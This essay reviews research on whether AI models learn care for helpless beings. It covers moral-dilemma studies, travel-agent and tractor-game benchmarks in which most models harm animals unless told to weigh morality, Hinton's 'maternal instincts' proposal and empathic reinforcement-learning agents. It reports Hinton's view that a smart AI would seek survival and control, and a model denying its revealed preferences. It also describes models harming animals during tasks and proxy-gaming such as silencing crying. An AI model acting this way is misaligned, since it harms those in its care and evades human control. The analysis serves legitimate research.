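A language model that comforts people is no evidence that care is convergent, because it learned to do so from human text. Similarly, a toy dolphin's streamlined body doesn't add to the evidence from sharks and ichthyosaurs that fast swimming produces this shape, because the toymaker copied a dolphin. A hundred models that learned from much the same text add little to the evidence of one.

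Better evidence would come from learners trained without any human data, such as simple agents in simulated worlds. Researchers could also remove descriptions of care from a language model's training text and test whether the model still treats helplessness as a reason to help. Removing them thoroughly would be hard, since even words such as "orphan" and "nurse" convey something about care.

Care copied from human writing could still be useful, but we would expect it to reflect human attitudes, including inconsistent ones such as caring about animals while eating veal. *Moral Machine* experiments, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, provide some evidence that models copy us. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human preferences more closely, even after adjusting for model family and reasoning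 ability. A general concern for others that arose independently would not obviously match human preferences so well.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph et al., 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. Users asked for an experience, such as a cultural spectacle in Seville, without mentioning animal welfare. The model then bought tickets from a list of six to eight options. The option that best matched the request always involved exploiting animals. An agent that picked at random would avoid such options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%. Human travel agents might also book whatever best fits the request, but nobody has tested them on the same scenarios.

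The differences between scenarios are more informative. On average, the models avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided an activity more often when welfare problems made up a larger share of the web searches, news coverage and encyclopaedia text about it (rank correlation 0.58). There were only 13 scenarios, and the researchers could not inspect the training data, but the pattern fits copying from public discussion better than a response to the animals' own features.

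### How models answer moral questions

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat (49% vs. 28%), much as Western societies do. In a separate test, the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

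The researchers also compared seven models with people. When two boats were sinking, the models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. But when a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine, the models had no preference if the question said that the two had equal cognitive capacities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee if it had the higher capacity. People favoured the human every time.

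When both patients were human, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with the higher cognitive capacity, while people did so only weakly. This is worrying for people with severe cognitive disabilities. A parental mechanism should instead produce more concern for the more helpless patient. However, the question drew attention to capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that models might give similar weight to an irrelevant feature if a question emphasised it.

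Other results suggest more concern for vulnerable people. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models favoured unhealthy people over healthy ones and poor people over rich ones when they read about a dilemma. These preferences mostly disappeared when the models received the dilemma as an image. People, by contrast, donated more for a sick child when they were also given the child's photograph, name and age.

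Models can also give inconsistent answers about whose lives matter. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred a model's values from its many choices between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. When asked directly, it might deny having this preference.

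This evidence has gaps. *AccessEval* (2025) tests models for disability bias, but it doesn't measure what a model would give up to help a disabled person. There seem to be no direct measurements of models' concern for infants. The Moral Machine's question about age, as *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) describes it, compares the young with the elderly, so a preference for the young could reflect the years they have left. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest varying cuteness in future work, which is needed to find out whether models have learned our bias towards large eyes and round cheeks.

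### When sparing an animal uses fuel

A model can express concern without giving anything up, so *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on concern when doing so uses fuel. Nine models each controlled two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or go around it, which usually used 2 units from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock used 10 units. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they evidently understood the rules.

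One version of the instructions said that the crew would be scored on its crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out, and neither said that sparing animals would count. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions omit morality |
|---|---|---|
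| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Most of these models could recognise that a moral agent would spare a pig, but they rarely spared one themselves unless the instructions raised the subject. Even then, Haiku ran over 94.3% of the animals when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning. Four unrelated lines about how to drive the tractor also raised the rate from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini. Filler text of the same length hardly changed Gemini's rate.

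Going around animals required little sacrifice, since no tractor ever ran out of fuel and about 22% of detours used no extra fuel. Some models still drove over animals even when a detour used no extra fuel. Fuel use affected Sonnet 5's choices most clearly, as it drove over 17% of animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra spared about 95% even when detours used the most fuel.

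All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and over boars more often than pigs. They may have treated farm animals as property, or wild ones as pests. Jotautaitė and colleagues found more protection for animals that people do not farm, but they asked about cats, dogs and dolphins rather than boars and opossums. The farm game is weak evidence about cuteness, because the models saw only the animals' names, not their faces.

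The two studies by Brazilek's teams share two authors, so independent tests would be useful. The studies also measured different things, and of the four models tested in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst on the farm. A model's concern in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its concern in another. Its behavior in a game with imaginary animals may also not reliably predict what it would do with real ones.

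### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, wants developers to build care into AI deliberately. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton expects any sufficiently smart AI with goals to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he thinks people will not be able to dominate an AI more intelligent than they are. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AI systems to relate to people as a mother does to her baby.

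Hinton also has an answer to Soares's worry that an AI might reflect on its kindness and discard it. He thinks most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct because they would not want us to die. He was still making the proposal in February 2026, in a Canadian radio interview (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

Hinton's example of a mother and baby is weaker than it sounds, because the baby influences its mother without controlling her. Its cry can get her out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it sees a doctor. The baby also eventually grows up and makes its own decisions, which people in Hinton's plan might never do.

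Hinton leaves unclear whether the baby would be one user, everyone alive or future generations too, and he does not say whether animals would count. This matters because parental care can exclude strangers' young and even some of a parent's own, and an AI that faithfully copied it might also copy these limits.

He also does not explain how to produce the instinct or why companies would try. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that short-term profits drive their research.

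The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. According to Boran, Thagard argues that a machine could at best simulate caring, and might behave differently when its incentives changed. Biology may matter less than Thagard suggests, since Rosenblatt's virgin rats came to care for pups without the hormones of pregnancy. But the rats still had a mammalian brain, and nobody knows how to turn its maternal circuits into a training method. The worry about reliability is serious whether or not a machine can really care, since a few lines about driving made some models spare far fewer animals in the farm game.

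Boran objects that the metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Male rats also learn to care for pups and male chimpanzees adopt orphans, which supports her first point. Calling the instinct "parental" would address part of her objection. She also thinks talk of AI mothers distracts from governance and from holding AI companies accountable.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her concern applies to fatherly care as much as to motherly care. An AI that saw all of us as children might help us readily but ignore our views, as some people do with disabled adults.

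### Caring about the wrong things

An AI that relied on cues, as parents do, could make similar mistakes. If it responded to crying, it might tend to a crying doll while ignoring a man whose chronic pain has made him quiet. People or other AI systems could exploit it by imitating distress, as cuckoo chicks exploit their hosts. The AI could also remove the cue without meeting the need. For example, if its goal were to stop the sound of crying, it might soundproof the nursery instead of feeding the baby.

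Designers could choose better cues than a round face, but they would still have the same trade-off as parents between wasting care and missing some who need it. In a mild example of wasted care from the farm game, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided 99% of hay bales when the instructions mentioned morality, often to keep from damaging them, although hay bales cannot suffer.

### Building concern into a learner

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, made an early attempt based on the golden rule. They started with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version, Empathic DQN, also imagines that the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and uses the agent's own experience to estimate how good the neighbour's position would be. It then learns to choose actions according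 to

combined value = β × value to itself + (1 − β) × value in the other's place

where β measures selfishness. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 only the other.

In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in working order. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which helped them survive because the cat was the only danger. Robots with a lower β harmed it less and learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

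The cat had nothing to offer the robot, so this is a simple case of built-in concern for an animal that could not reciprocate. The selfish robots had learned without human data and showed no such concern. This is weak evidence against the idea that nearly all learners converge on care, because the robots were very simple and their world was tiny.

In the second test, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 point, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. All nine were worth 5.4 points if one of them took them all, but 4.0 + 3.4 = 7.4 if they split them five and four. Robots that gave themselves and the human equal weight, with β at 0.5, divided the batteries most equally. Robots with β at 0.25 ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

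Empathic DQN assumes that what is good or bad for the agent is also good or bad for anyone else in the same position. This works for collisions, but a robot that gains from plugging itself into a wall should not conclude that a cat would too. A robot that nothing could harm would never learn that collisions are bad, so imagining itself in the cat's place would give it no reason to be careful. The researchers also programmed this swap of places by hand, and it worked even when the robot could not see the cat.

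*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the learner and the other agent want the same things. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining chocolate instead. Similarly, the system alters the other agent's situation as little as possible until the learner would act as the other does. If the learner likes green pellets and the other agent moves towards a red one, the system represents the red pellet as green. It then uses the learner's own values to estimate how much the other agent wants the pellet.

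Senadeera and colleagues tested the system in grid games. In some games, the learner could accept a small loss to press a button that let the other agent out from behind a closed door. They report that the system estimated the other agent's values more reliably across different layouts. But the two agents must still have comparable goals and the same possible actions, and the system learns the other agent's values by observing its actions. A newborn or a profoundly disabled person may be able to do very little about their needs, so the system would have little to learn from.

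The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* helped a partner when its distress disturbed their own internal balance. They could read its expressions only by assuming that its body worked somewhat like their own. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) built a similar agent that chose actions only by their predicted effect on its own state. In a simple test, the agent switched from eating food to passing it to its partner once its state was coupled strongly enough to the partner's. In a longer task, it fetched food and carried it to the partner.

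Information about the partner's state made no difference without the coupling, and helping stopped when Sanyal turned the coupling off. Even with the coupling on, the agent did not reliably rescue its partner when staying alive used more energy. Byrnes thinks lasting concern requires an innate drive, and the coupling works like one. In principle, a designer could connect an agent to a being very different from the agent, for example by making a baby's falling temperature disturb the agent's own balance. The designer would then have to decide which beings to connect and how to measure their needs.

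*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* proposes giving language models an inner motivation to maximise the reward of others, which developers would train by simulating conversations. The model would have to work out what is good for people, but it would not have to want what they want. Infants, animals and some profoundly disabled people cannot explain in conversation what is good for them, so the model would have to learn about their needs in some other way.
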